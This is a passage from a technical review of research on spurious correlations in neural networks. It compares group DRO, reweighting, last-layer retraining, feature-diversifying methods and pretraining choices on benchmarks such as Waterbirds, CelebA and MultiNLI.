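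The lead on CelebA is the most credible of these because it comes from three runs of each method, with standard deviations of 0.9 points for ordinary training and 0.1 for group DRO. The group DRO scores on FMOW, MultiNLI and CivilComments have no error bars, so differences of about one point there may be due to chance. The X-ray training set has no group labels, so neither group DRO nor group reweighting can be used on it.

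On CivilComments, retraining the last layer lowered the score of the early-stopped group DRO network from 80.4% to 77.3%. The representation did not change, so a linear layer that reaches 80.4% exists, but the retraining procedure did not find it. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure does not always find the best one. If each network keeps the better of its two last layers, group DRO leads ordinary training by 0.9 to 1.7 points on four of the five benchmarks and trails by 0.4 points on Waterbirds. Group DRO may therefore improve the representation slightly, but this benefit is far smaller than the one seen before retraining.

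The clearest effect of a training method on decoded accuracy is a drop on CelebA. Group reweighting until the last epoch gave 85.4%, 4 points below ordinary training. With early stopping, it gave 89.8%.

### The last layers of group DRO networks

Izmailov and colleagues also retrained the last layers of many group DRO networks with different settings. They took two checkpoints (saved versions of the network) from each run, the early-stopped one and the last one.

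Retraining did not improve the best group DRO networks, except on FMOW, where the new layer also adapts the network to more recent images. Their original last layers were apparently close to the best available. Most of the last checkpoints had poor worst-group accuracy, which retraining greatly improved. On Waterbirds, for example, it rose from 68.5% to 88.2%. These networks still contained a good core feature but gave it too little weight.

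Together with the similar decoded accuracies, this suggests that group DRO works mostly by weighting the features better. Some of that reweighting may happen in the extractor rather than the last layer. In the toy formula from the first section, score = a × c + b × s, doubling the size of c in the extractor has the same effect as doubling a. Last-layer retraining hides such a change because it rescales every activation and then fits new weights. The comparison shows that the core feature is about equally readable after both kinds of training, but the extractors could still differ in other ways.

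### Early stopping and training length

On some datasets, all three robust methods depend heavily on early stopping. On CelebA, stopping early raised base accuracy from 46.1% to 76.8% for class reweighting and from 49.1% to 83.7% for group reweighting. Decoded accuracy rose much less, by 1.3 and 4.4 points respectively. On Waterbirds, stopping group DRO early raised base accuracy by 22.2 points and decoded accuracy by 1.7 points.

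Izmailov and colleagues also measured decoded accuracy after each epoch. With ordinary training, it came close to its best value within five epochs on every dataset. Five epochs is about 24,000 image presentations on Waterbirds and 814,000 on CelebA. Further training generally neither raised nor lowered it, even when base accuracy fell. The full runs lasted 100 epochs on Waterbirds, 20 on the other image datasets and 10 on the text datasets.

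Five epochs were generally enough for group DRO as well, but its decoded accuracy was less stable on Waterbirds and CelebA. On Waterbirds, decoded accuracy declined as training continued, though less than base accuracy did. Late in training, then, the spurious feature mainly gains weight, and in some cases the core feature is also partly lost.

These networks started from pretrained weights, so the five epochs do not include the time needed to learn basic visual or linguistic features. The finding also may not hold for much longer training. Hill and colleagues looked for neural collapse, where the representations of all training examples in a class shrink to a single point, on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. Collapse did not seem to occur within the usual number of epochs. Networks trained long enough to collapse might lose information that shorter training preserves.

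### Why reweighting has little left to act on

A large network can fit every training example, including the minority examples. All group losses are then close to zero, so the average and the maximum are both near their minimum. With standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO and ordinary training both fitted nearly all the training data. Their worst-group test accuracy was the same on CelebA (41.1%) and almost the same on MultiNLI (66.4% for group DRO and 65.7% for ordinary training). On Waterbirds, group DRO did better, with 76.9% against 60.0% for ordinary training.

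Ordinary training and group DRO produce different networks when training stops before the network fits the training data perfectly, or when a strong weight penalty prevents a perfect fit. The network then makes some errors on the training data, and the objective affects which groups they fall in. With early stopping on Waterbirds, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 7.1% on the training images and 6.7% on the test images, while group DRO reached 74.2% and 86.0%.

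Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, studied the same problem with fixed class weights. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish 5,000 cat photos from 5,000 dog photos, weighting the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, the weights had no clear effect on this number at most ratios. Networks trained with different class weights also agreed on individual images about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point.

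The explanation involves the shape of the loss. For a correctly classified example, the usual classification loss is about exp(−k × m), where m is the example's distance from the decision boundary and k is the overall scale of the network's weights. Once every example is on the correct side, the network can reduce the loss further by increasing k. Consider two examples at distances 1 and 2, where the farther one has a weight of 62. Their contributions are

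nearer example: exp(−k)
farther example: 62 × exp(−2k).

The two examples contribute equally when k is about 4.1. At k = 10, the farther example contributes only 0.3% as much as the nearer one, despite its weight. The examples closest to the boundary determine its position, and it approaches the max-margin solution, the boundary with the largest possible distance to the nearest examples. This solution depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, developed a formal theory of this effect and extended it to weights that are adjusted during training.

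Byrd and Lipton also found exceptions. Penalizing large model weights restored part of the effect of reweighting, because it limits k, but dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training, did not. Removing examples from one class had a lasting effect, unlike reweighting. In a residual network with batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, the class weights still mattered after 1,000 epochs. ResNet-50 uses batch normalization too. For BERT, the effect took more than 100 epochs to settle, ten times as long as the text runs of Izmailov and colleagues. Byrd and Lipton weighted classes, not groups, and their data had no deliberate spurious correlation. Their experiments therefore explain a tendency but don't imply that reweighting will have no effect on these benchmarks.

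### A theory that includes group DRO

Group DRO changes its weights during training, so results for fixed weights do not automatically apply to it. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, analyzed all methods that minimize

q₁ × loss₁ + q₂ × loss₂ + … + qₙ × lossₙ,

where the weights q add up to 1 and may change at every step. Ordinary training, group reweighting and group DRO are all special cases.

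The simplest proof is for a linear model with more parameters than training examples and a squared-error loss. If x is an example's input and θ is the vector of parameters, each training step changes θ by

−(step size) × Σ q × x × (prediction − target).

Each training step changes the parameters by a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the total change from the starting point is also a weighted sum of them. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such sum makes every prediction correct. The weights q affect the path and speed of training, but any method that reaches zero training error ends at the same parameters, which depend only on the starting point and the training examples.

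Zhai and colleagues trained a linear model on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, group reweighting and group DRO converged to the same parameters. They also proved that the difference between the outputs of a reweighted and an ordinary neural network approaches zero as the networks get wider. A weight penalty changes this only if it is strong enough to keep the training loss clearly above zero. If the loss still falls below a small value ε, the outputs differ by at most about √ε.

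The proofs need strong assumptions:

- The model is linear or a very wide, fully connected network, which behaves almost like a linear model during training.
- Training continues for a long time without early stopping, with a small step size.
- In the results without a penalty, the weights q settle at fixed values above zero.
- For classification, the result for wide networks requires a weight penalty, because without one the parameters grow without limit and the linear approximation fails.

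The theory fits some of the late checkpoints. On Waterbirds, base accuracies at the last epoch were 68.9% for ordinary training, 67.7% for group reweighting and 68.5% for group DRO. But on CelebA, group DRO was still 22 points ahead of ordinary training at the last epoch, perhaps because its tuning included stronger weight penalties.

Early-stopped group DRO falls outside the theory, and its predictions differ greatly from those of ordinary training. The theory does not explain why the core feature is no easier to decode after group DRO than after ordinary training. A plausible reason is that both methods start from the same pretrained weights and learn from the same images. The label follows the bird in every group, so the network also learns about birds from the majority images. Reweighting repeats the 56 photos of waterbirds on land more often but adds no new ones. Izmailov and colleagues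 did not test this explanation directly.

### Possible biases in the comparison

Pretraining could have hidden differences between the methods. On Waterbirds, ImageNet features alone give a decoded accuracy of about 88%, which leaves little room for improvement. MultiNLI is a better test because BERT's decoded accuracy before fine-tuning was 37.4%, not much above the 33% expected from guessing among three classes. Fine-tuning therefore produced most of the decodable core feature, yet the decoded accuracies of the training methods still differed by at most 1.7 points.

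The tuning favored group DRO before retraining, because the other methods used default settings. But it may have disadvantaged group DRO after retraining, because Izmailov and colleagues chose the run with the best base accuracy and could have passed over one with a better core feature but a worse last layer. Searching for the group DRO settings with the highest decoded accuracy would better test whether the objective can improve the representation.

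Last-layer retraining also uses held-out examples with group labels. This gives no method an advantage when every network's last layer is retrained on the same data. It matters when ordinary training with retraining is compared with group DRO without it, because only the first network has learned from the extra examples. Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining the last layer works less well on reused training data than on held-out data. The usual comparison also retrains the last layer on plenty of balanced examples, so it could miss a benefit of group DRO that appears only when such examples are scarce.

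### Networks trained from scratch

In *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023) compared pretrained networks with networks trained from random weights. They used a related method called Just Train Twice (JTT) instead of group DRO in this experiment. JTT trains one network in the ordinary way, then trains a second with more weight on the training examples the first got wrong. They used a vision transformer for images and BERT for text. The table shows average and worst-group accuracy when they used validation group labels to choose the settings.

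| Dataset and starting point | Ordinary training: average, worst | JTT: average, worst |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, random weights | 53.3, 10.1 | 56.2, 49.9 |
| Waterbirds, pretrained | 94.1, 85.4 | 94.0, 85.9 |
| 5% of CivilComments, random weights | 74.4, 54.0 | 74.3, 58.7 |
| 5% of CivilComments, pretrained | 81.4, 67.4 | 81.3, 68.0 |

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that robust methods help far more without pretraining, and they urge caution about applying older results to pretrained networks. However, the 40-point gain on Waterbirds is weak evidence about the core feature, because JTT's worst-group accuracy is almost exactly the 50% that random guessing would score in every group. The JTT network may have stopped relying on the background without learning to recognize birds. The smaller gain on CivilComments is more convincing because average accuracy stayed the same, well above 50%.

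These are all base accuracies, so they do not show whether JTT improved the representation. The small gains after pretraining may also be specific to JTT. With the same pretrained vision transformer on Waterbirds, group DRO reached 93.9% accuracy on the worst group, 8.5 points higher than ordinary training.

### Evidence from 2023 to 2026

Later studies support the importance of group balance and early stopping, although they mostly measure finished classifiers. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 networks to compare 20 training methods on 12 datasets. The methods improved accuracy in the weaker groups for some kinds of difference between training and test data but not others.

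*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) examined class balancing during fine-tuning. With standard settings, worst-group accuracy collapsed when training either showed the network the smaller class more often or gave that class more weight in the loss. Removing examples from the larger class instead could also lower worst-group accuracy on some datasets. *Group Robustness under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025), a master's thesis on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, explains that the removed examples may include important minority examples. Combining the two approaches, by removing some examples and repeating others, avoided much of the instability.

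Hill and colleagues, who traced the benefit of retraining to better-balanced data, provide more direct support for the weighting explanation. When the amount of data and the group balance were equal, the worst-group accuracies of last-layer retraining and ordinary training correlated above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. They again used a pretrained ResNet-50 and BERT, so their study does not extend the result to current large models.

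Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested group DRO and last-layer retraining under harsher conditions. They used very small datasets with extremely strong spurious correlations, including in the validation data, and applied each method to a network that already relied on the spurious feature. Group DRO and last-layer retraining generally did worse than methods that use explanations of the network's decisions. The most consistent explanation-based method adds training images altered just enough to change the network's decision. The validation data contained so few minority examples that choosing settings became unreliable. The same scarcity would affect early stopping by worst-group validation accuracy, which group DRO depends on in the six-benchmark comparison.

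## Training methods designed to improve the features themselves

Group DRO and reweighting change how much each training example counts, and neither clearly improves the core feature. Izmailov and colleagues therefore ended their 2022 study by asking whether any method can produce a much better representation than ordinary training of the same network. They suggested testing methods that make networks learn more varied features, including Rich Feature Construction. Papers on most of these methods report large gains in worst-group accuracy. As with group DRO, the question is how much of the gain remains once the ordinary network's last layer is retrained.

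### Label noise and the core feature

Ordinary training can damage the core feature when labels are noisy. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of noise. Core noise is the part of the label that the core feature cannot explain, for example because some birds are mislabeled. Spurious noise is the part of the spurious feature that the label cannot explain. Waterbirds has 5% spurious noise, because 5% of the birds appear on the background typical of the other class. Ye and colleagues treat its core noise as zero.

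They analyze a two-layer linear network trained with a squared-error loss on unlimited data. The lowest training loss comes from a mixture of both features, in which

weight of core feature = spurious noise variance / (core noise variance + spurious noise variance),

and the spurious feature gets the rest. Suppose that the spurious noise variance is four times the core noise variance, and that the representation is a single number. That number is then 0.8 × core feature + 0.2 × spurious feature. On test data without the correlation, the spurious feature is pure noise. A new last layer can restore the core feature to full strength by multiplying the number by 1.25, which leaves noise with a weight of only 0.25. If the two variances are swapped, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. Restoring the core feature then means multiplying by 5, and the noise gets a weight of 4.

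When core noise is the smaller of the two, Ye and colleagues prove that the test error after retraining approaches at most

(1 + core noise variance / spurious noise variance) × lowest possible error.

In the first example, the error is 25% above the minimum. They prove that the error can be several times the minimum when core noise is larger.

They tested the condition on Dominoes, a dataset of images that pair a digit (the spurious half) with a car or truck (the core half). They set spurious noise and core noise each to 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20%. For each of the 25 combinations, they measured the decoded accuracy of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 before and after ordinary training on Dominoes. Training improved decoded accuracy by up to 6.7 points when spurious noise was larger and reduced it by up to 12 points when core noise was larger. The test labels were clean, so the reduction reflects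 real suppression.

On Waterbirds, Ye and colleagues added core noise by flipping some labels and kept the spurious noise at 5%. Ordinary training improved on the pretrained features by 1.8 points with no added core noise, but did worse than them by 5.5 points with 10%. It was already harmful at 6%, just above the spurious noise level. On CelebA, training could still help when core noise exceeded spurious noise. After the researchers removed most of the non-blond women to reduce spurious noise to 6%, training improved on the pretrained features by 0.5 points at 10% core noise.

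### Freeze then Train

Ye and colleagues' remedy is to set aside part of the pretrained representation before the labels can affect it.

1. Run the training images through the pretrained network and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. This step uses no labels.
2. Keep enough of these directions to fill a fixed share of the final representation, 25% by default, and freeze them.
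3. Take a second copy of the pretrained network and train it in the ordinary way to supply the other 75%, together with a last layer that receives both parts.
4. Fit a new last layer to data without the spurious correlation.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. Every network has a retrained last layer, so any gain must come from the representation. Noisy labels make the usual four groups unreliable, so Ye and colleagues compare only two groups, defined by the spurious feature. Their scores are not comparable with those of other studies for this reason.

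| Dataset and core noise | Ordinary training | Freeze then Train | Frozen PCA features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 0% | 95.0 | 94.5 | 93.2 |
| Waterbirds, 10% | 87.6 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| CelebA, 0% | 95.0 | 95.3 | 92.5 |
| CelebA, 10% | 92.4 | 93.1 | 91.9 |

On Waterbirds with 10% core noise, Freeze then Train beats ordinary training by 4.8 points and the best rival method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), by 4.5. IRM is designed to learn features whose relation to the label is the same in several training environments. But the frozen features alone do slightly better than the full method, so on Waterbirds the method preserves what the network learned from ImageNet and adds nothing to it. CelebA gives better evidence for combining frozen and trained features, because the combination beats either alone, though its gain over ordinary training is only 0.7 points. Across the 25 Dominoes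 settings, the average gain over ordinary training was 4.1 points.

The method makes almost no difference without added noise. It also uses two copies of the network, so testing it is not strictly a comparison of ways to train the same network. And it needs a good pretrained network to start from. Ye and colleagues expect PCA to fail on random weights.

The same experiment shows that a robust method can make the representation worse. Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to misclassified examples, reached 78.6% on Waterbirds with 10% core noise, 9 points below ordinary training. Many of the examples it emphasized were probably mislabeled.

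### Rich Feature Construction

*Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2022) also uses a network's mistakes, but to find features the network has missed. The method, called Bonsai, trains several networks and then combines their features into a single network.

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, stop before it overfits, and sort the training examples into those it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
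2. Train a new network from random weights to minimize the larger of the losses on these two sets. If it relied on the same feature as the first network, it would fail on the second set, so it has to find another.
3. Sort the examples again by the new network's mistakes, add these sets to the earlier ones, and repeat for a chosen number of rounds.
4. Train a final network that has one linear output layer for each earlier network and reproduces all of their predictions. The output layers share one extractor, which must therefore represent the features from every round.

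Zhang and colleagues first tested this on ColoredMNIST, a dataset of colored digits. The label indicates whether the digit is below 5, but is deliberately wrong for 25% of images. Color agrees with the label for 80% of images in one training set and 90% in another, but only 10% in the test set. Core noise is therefore higher than spurious noise in training, and Ye and colleagues expect ordinary training to do badly in this case.

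Six robust methods scored between 68.4% and 70.4% when they used the frozen Bonsai features. They scored between 50.7% and 69.3% when they started from an ordinarily trained network and could change all of its layers. A network trained without color reached 72.1%. The Bonsai features raised the best score by only about one point and mainly helped by making the weaker methods reliable. Zhang and colleagues chose the settings using test data.

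Their second dataset, Camelyon17, tests tumor detection in tissue images. The training images come from three hospitals and the test images from a fourth. Ordinary training reached 70.2% on average, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points over five runs. Training a last layer on frozen features from two rounds of Bonsai reached 78.6%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. A third round lowered the score to 73.3% because it added weaker features that the final network also had to represent.

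Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary training does not learn rich enough features for Camelyon17. But they trained the last layers on the original three hospitals, where misleading cues still predict the label. They did not retrain the ordinary network's last layer on data without those cues, so the 8-point gain could come from better features or from better weighting of existing features.

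### Feature-augmented training

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, made the missing comparison when they introduced a related method, feature-augmented training (FeAT). It improves a single network over several rounds instead of training separate ones. Each round starts with a new, random last layer and minimizes

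(largest loss on any set of previously misclassified examples, using the new last layer)
+ λ × (sum of losses on the sets of previously correct examples, using the old last layers).

The first term rewards new features, while the second preserves the old ones by requiring the old last layers to keep working as the extractor changes. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. After each round, the procedure sorts the training examples again, and it stops when the network can no longer fit the data well. The final network's last layer is the average of the last layers from all rounds. In practice, Chen and colleagues kept only the most recent sets and last layer to save memory.

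Stopping after the right round is essential. On ColoredMNIST, test accuracy was 11.1% after the first round, 70.6% after the second and 10.1% after the third. In the third round, the model lost what it had learned in the second, and its accuracy on the examples meant to preserve old features fell from 88.1% to 43.8%.

The next table compares the methods on three *WILDS* datasets, with and without last-layer retraining. It shows average accuracy for Camelyon17 and worst-group accuracy for the others, in percent.

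| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Rich Feature Construction | FeAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 74.3 | 74.0 | 77.8 |
| Camelyon17, retrained | 95.1 | 95.2 | 95.3 |
| CivilComments | 55.5 | 63.3 | 68.1 |
| CivilComments, retrained | 77.3 | 77.1 | 77.3 |
| FMOW | 33.6 | 31.9 | 33.1 |
| FMOW, retrained | 42.0 | 43.3 | 43.5 |

On CivilComments, FeAT beats ordinary training by 12.6 points without retraining the last layer, but the two score the same with retraining. FeAT's 1.6-point lead on FMOW is about as large as the variation between runs. Camelyon17 is a weaker test because Chen and colleagues had no suitable validation set and retrained the last layer on a random mixture of training and test data. All three representations then score about 95%, which leaves little room for differences. Chen and colleagues describe FeAT's features as consistently the best, but these results show no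 clear advantage over the features from ordinary training.

ColoredMNIST provides more evidence that the features themselves improve. Chen and colleagues froze each representation and trained classifiers on it with seven robust methods. The scores ranged from 59.8% to 67.7% on ordinary features and from 65.8% to 70.8% on FeAT features. The classifiers were trained only on the original training environments, so this is not the usual balanced test. Still, several methods gained 5 points or more with the extractors frozen. As in the experiments of Ye and colleagues, a benefit appears where the spurious feature predicts the training labels better than the core feature does.

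### Progressive data expansion

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, try to prevent the spurious feature from getting a head start. They analyze a small convolutional network whose units cube their inputs. If x measures how strongly a unit responds to a feature, each training step changes it roughly to

new x = x + step size × A × x².

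Growth depends on the square of x, so a feature with a slightly larger A soon leaves the other far behind. If r is the correlation strength, the spurious feature wins when

(core strength)³ < (2r − 1) × (spurious strength)³,

where strength is the size of the feature's signal in the input. At r = 95%, the spurious feature needs to be only about 4% stronger. At r = 50%, the right side is zero and the spurious feature has no advantage. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives nearly the same condition, without the cubes, from a different model of training.

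Deng, Yang and colleagues prove that when the condition holds, the network barely learns the core feature. The proof covers only the early part of training, from random weights, so it need not contradict the high decoded accuracies on Waterbirds. Chen and colleagues found that a network without the cubing step learns both features at once, but learns the spurious one faster. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) offers an account of what happens later. Once a network fits the majority examples through the spurious feature, those examples barely change its weights any further. The minority examples then have more influence, enough for capable models to learn the harder feature.

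Progressive data expansion begins with a balanced training set, in which every group is cut to the size of the smallest. For Waterbirds, this set has 4 × 56 = 224 images. After a warm-up on this set, the procedure adds the remaining images in small random batches, ten at a time in the best Waterbirds runs. Training uses momentum, a running average of past updates, which should keep the network moving in the direction it took during the warm-up. When Deng, Yang and colleagues reset the momentum after the warm-up, accuracy on Waterbirds fell quickly. In a simulation, gradual expansion mattered more, with worst-group accuracy of 93.0%, compared with 74.2% when all the remaining data was added at once.

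On real data, they compared worst-group accuracy with published results for last-layer retraining.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Progressive expansion | Ordinary training, retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.0 | 90.3 | 92.9 |
| CelebA | 45.0 | 91.0 | 88.3 |
| CivilComments | 58.2 | 71.5 | 70.1 |

Retraining the baseline's last layer removes most of the gain on CelebA and CivilComments and reverses it on Waterbirds. The remaining 2.7 points on CelebA could reflect a better core feature, but Deng, Yang and colleagues did not retrain the last layers of their own networks. They measured the features directly only in simulations, and for photographs they show heat maps of the regions that influence the prediction. Izmailov and colleagues got a higher score on CelebA, 89.4%, by retraining the last layer after ordinary training, which would reduce the lead to 1.6 points.

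### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*Let Samples Speak* (2025) assumes that networks learn both core and spurious features and become biased only when the spurious one is stronger. Its method transforms the representation to remove the spurious part and then updates the classifier. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) instead changes how features form, by removing from each training step the part that lies along the top singular vectors, the directions that dominate learning. This uncovered more complex features in a test with an extremely easy competing feature, but whether it works in larger networks remains open.

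The most direct recent test comes from Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*. They add a penalty to the training loss that pulls together examples of the same class with different spurious features:

penalty = average over classes of ‖mean representation with the spurious feature − mean representation without it‖² / number of activations.

The penalty requires group labels for the training data. The table shows worst-group accuracy without and with the penalty, averaged over three runs of a ResNet-50. UrbanCars has two classes, urban and country, and two spurious features, the background and a second object.

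| Dataset | Original last layer | Retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.0 → 83.2 | 91.3 → 91.4 |
| CelebA | 49.1 → 50.6 | 81.3 → 85.4 |
| UrbanCars | 56.7 → 82.7 | 78.1 → 83.9 |

On UrbanCars, retraining shrinks the gain from 26.0 points to 5.8, which is still well above the variation between runs. This is the clearest improvement in decoded accuracy from any of these methods without added label noise. The 4.1-point gain on CelebA is less certain because the standard deviations are about 2 points. On Waterbirds, almost no gain remains after retraining.

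Deng, Lin and Yang also froze several ResNet-18 networks trained on CelebA and fitted new last layers to them. When these layers were fitted on balanced data, worst-group accuracy was about 79% to 84% for every training method. When they were fitted on the original biased data, it was 40.0% for ordinary training, 40.7% for group DRO and 64.1% for group DRO with the penalty. Adding the penalty to group DRO also lowered the accuracy of a linear decoder for gender, the spurious feature, from 92.5% to 72.2%. On CelebA, the penalty therefore mainly made the spurious feature harder to use, and had much less effect on how well the core feature could be decoded with balanced data.

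## Pretraining: the same network from different starting points

Most of the networks compared so far started from pretrained weights, so their core features may come partly from pretraining rather than from fine-tuning, the further training on the task data. To examine this, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the same network from different starting weights and decoded the core feature before and after fine-tuning.

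### ResNet-50 from five starting points

They trained a ResNet-50 on each of their four image datasets from five sets of starting weights. One set was random. The other four came from pretraining on ImageNet-1k, the version of ImageNet with 1,000 categories, by different methods:

- Supervised pretraining teaches the network to predict the category of each photo.
- SimCLR makes two altered copies of each photo, for example by cropping and recoloring it. It pulls the representations of the two copies together and pushes those of different photos apart.
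- Barlow Twins also compares two copies. It makes each output number agree between the copies and keeps different output numbers uncorrelated.
- DINO trains the network to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself that receives a different crop of the photo.

SimCLR, Barlow Twins and DINO are self-supervised, meaning that they use no labels.

After last-layer retraining, the randomly initialized network did far worse than the pretrained ones on Waterbirds and FMOW. The gap was much smaller on CelebA, perhaps partly because CelebA has by far the most training images per class. Supervised pretraining gave the best results overall, but the self-supervised methods came close.

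Yang and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2023. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent before and after last-layer retraining. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays, and ImageNet-21k (also called ImageNet-22k) is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories.

| Pretraining of the ResNet | Waterbirds | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ImageNet-1k | 76.5 → 90.2 | 59.2 → 72.2 |
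| Supervised, ImageNet-21k | 74.5 → 90.2 | 51.4 → 70.0 |
| DINO, ImageNet-1k | 72.9 → 89.1 | 43.0 → 72.8 |
| Barlow Twins, ImageNet-1k | 67.3 → 88.3 | 46.2 → 74.7 |
| SimCLR, ImageNet-1k | 70.1 → 81.2 | 47.9 → 74.8 |

Supervised pretraining gives the highest decoded accuracy on Waterbirds, but SimCLR and Barlow Twins give the highest on the CheXpert X-rays. A plausible reason is that ImageNet includes many kinds of bird, so its labels help the network learn bird features but are of little use for lungs. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet did not help on either dataset. Ranking the methods by base accuracy would also have been wrong on CheXpert, where supervised pretraining on ImageNet-1k was at least 11 points ahead of the self-supervised methods before retraining and slightly behind all of them afterwards.

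### BERT from random and pretrained weights

For text, Izmailov and colleagues trained BERT-Base, the smaller of the two standard BERT models, on MultiNLI from three starting points. The English version was pretrained on Wikipedia and a collection of books, and the multilingual version on Wikipedia in many languages. The last column gives the worst-group accuracy of a linear decoder for the spurious feature, which is whether a negation word is present.

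| Starting weights | Average accuracy | Base accuracy, worst group | Decoded core accuracy | Decoded negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.1 | 26.0 | 45.4 | 94.9 |
| English text | 82.3 | 66.1 | 73.8 | 83.6 |
| Multilingual text | 80.5 | 62.1 | 72.0 | 83.9 |

The randomly initialized model learned only a weak core feature, 12 points above guessing, but its representation of the negation words was the best of the three. Detecting a few particular words is easy to learn from scratch, while judging whether one sentence follows from another requires a good deal of knowledge about language. Pretraining apparently supplies that knowledge, and most of it carries over even when much of the pretraining text is in other languages.

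The 28-point gap between random and English weights may overstate the benefit of pretraining. All three models trained for five epochs with a learning rate of 0.00001, which is typical for fine-tuning but very little training for a model that starts from random weights. Longer training might have narrowed the gap.

### Decoding before and after fine-tuning

To separate features learned in pretraining from those learned in fine-tuning, Izmailov and colleagues measured decoded core accuracy before and after fine-tuning. The table shows the results in percent. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network from 2022, here pretrained on ImageNet-22k, and DeBERTa is a successor to BERT.

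| Task and network | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 88.2 | 92.9 | 4.7 |
| Waterbirds, ConvNeXt Large | 94.0 | 94.3 | 0.3 |
| MultiNLI, BERT-Base | 37.4 | 73.8 | 36.4 |
| MultiNLI, BERT-Large | 34.4 | 76.6 | 42.2 |
| MultiNLI, DeBERTa-Base | 58.5 | 82.3 | 23.8 |
| MultiNLI, DeBERTa-Large | 61.8 | 84.8 | 23.0 |

On Waterbirds, a ConvNeXt that had never trained on the dataset did better than the roughly 91% that a ResNet-50 reaches with group DRO. Changing the pretraining had a larger effect than fine-tuning did. After fine-tuning, a ConvNeXt Large with an extra round of training on ImageNet-1k reached 97.2%, about 3 points more than the version without the extra round.

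CelebA lies between the two datasets in the table. The largest ConvNeXt reached 88.3% without training on CelebA, and the best fine-tuned network in the study reached 92.2%. On CelebA, FMOW and the chest X-rays, fine-tuning improved the decoded score of every network tested.

The MultiNLI results show that pretraining can improve what a model learns during fine-tuning, even when its representation scores poorly beforehand. Before fine-tuning, BERT-Base's representation was only 4 points better than guessing. If pretraining had contributed no more than that, the randomly initialized model should have nearly caught up, yet it finished 28 points behind. Pretraining must therefore have supplied something that fine-tuning could build on but that a linear decoder could not yet extract from the last layer.

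Fine-tuning also affected the spurious features, but the effect differed by dataset. Negation words became easier to decode in all four language models, from 69.9% to 83.6% in BERT-Base but only from 66.4% to 68.3% in DeBERTa-Large. Gender in CelebA became harder to decode in many networks, even though it predicts hair color in the training data. Waterbirds and FMOW showed no consistent change.

### The case against Waterbirds

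Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be a primary measure of feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining. Many of its bird species are categories in ImageNet-22k, so a network pretrained on that dataset may already recognize them before it sees the misleading backgrounds. With the usual ResNet-50, a training method that taught the network nothing about birds would still score about 88%, as long as it didn't damage the features the network already had.

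Starting from random weights removes the pretrained bird features, but the 4,795 images in Waterbirds are hardly enough for a network to learn to distinguish birds. A poor score might therefore be due to the small dataset and not the spurious correlation. Waterbirds is better suited to testing whether training preserves an existing core feature and how much weight the last layer gives it.

MultiNLI, FMOW and the chest X-rays are better tests of learning. Satellite images and X-rays look very different from the photos in ImageNet, so a network has to learn much of what it needs from the task data. But as described earlier, FMOW has no cue that a classifier should ignore, and retraining gives inconsistent results on the X-rays. MultiNLI is the strongest test of the three because it has a misleading cue and fine-tuning brings large gains. However, its cue may not be entirely spurious, since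 Holstege and colleagues point out that a classifier might need negation words to recognize when one sentence follows from another.

This argument has had little effect on common practice. Hill and colleagues (December 2025) and Holstege and colleagues (September 2026) still used Waterbirds with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet in their main experiments.

### Learning with and without labels on the biased data

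The experiments with ImageNet weights compare methods of pretraining on data without the later task's spurious correlation. In *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) instead trained networks on the biased data. They compared ordinary supervised training with three self-supervised methods, including SimCLR, and four kinds of autoencoder (networks that compress an image into a short vector and reconstruct the image from it). They then froze each network and fitted a new last layer to a small amount of data without the correlation.

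Supervised training rewards a feature only if it helps predict the label, so when a simple cue already predicts the label perfectly, a second feature brings no benefit. Self-supervised methods and autoencoders use no labels, and their objectives reward features that capture more of the image's content. Shi and colleagues therefore expected these methods to retain more of the core feature.

The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, for each type of training, except for FMOW, where it shows accuracy in the worst region. In the paired images, a handwritten digit appears with a car or an airplane, and the digit perfectly predicts the object during training. In the colored shapes, each of three shapes has its own color. For the tumor dataset Camelyon17 and for FMOW, Shi and colleagues also made versions in which the hospital or region is perfectly correlated with the label.

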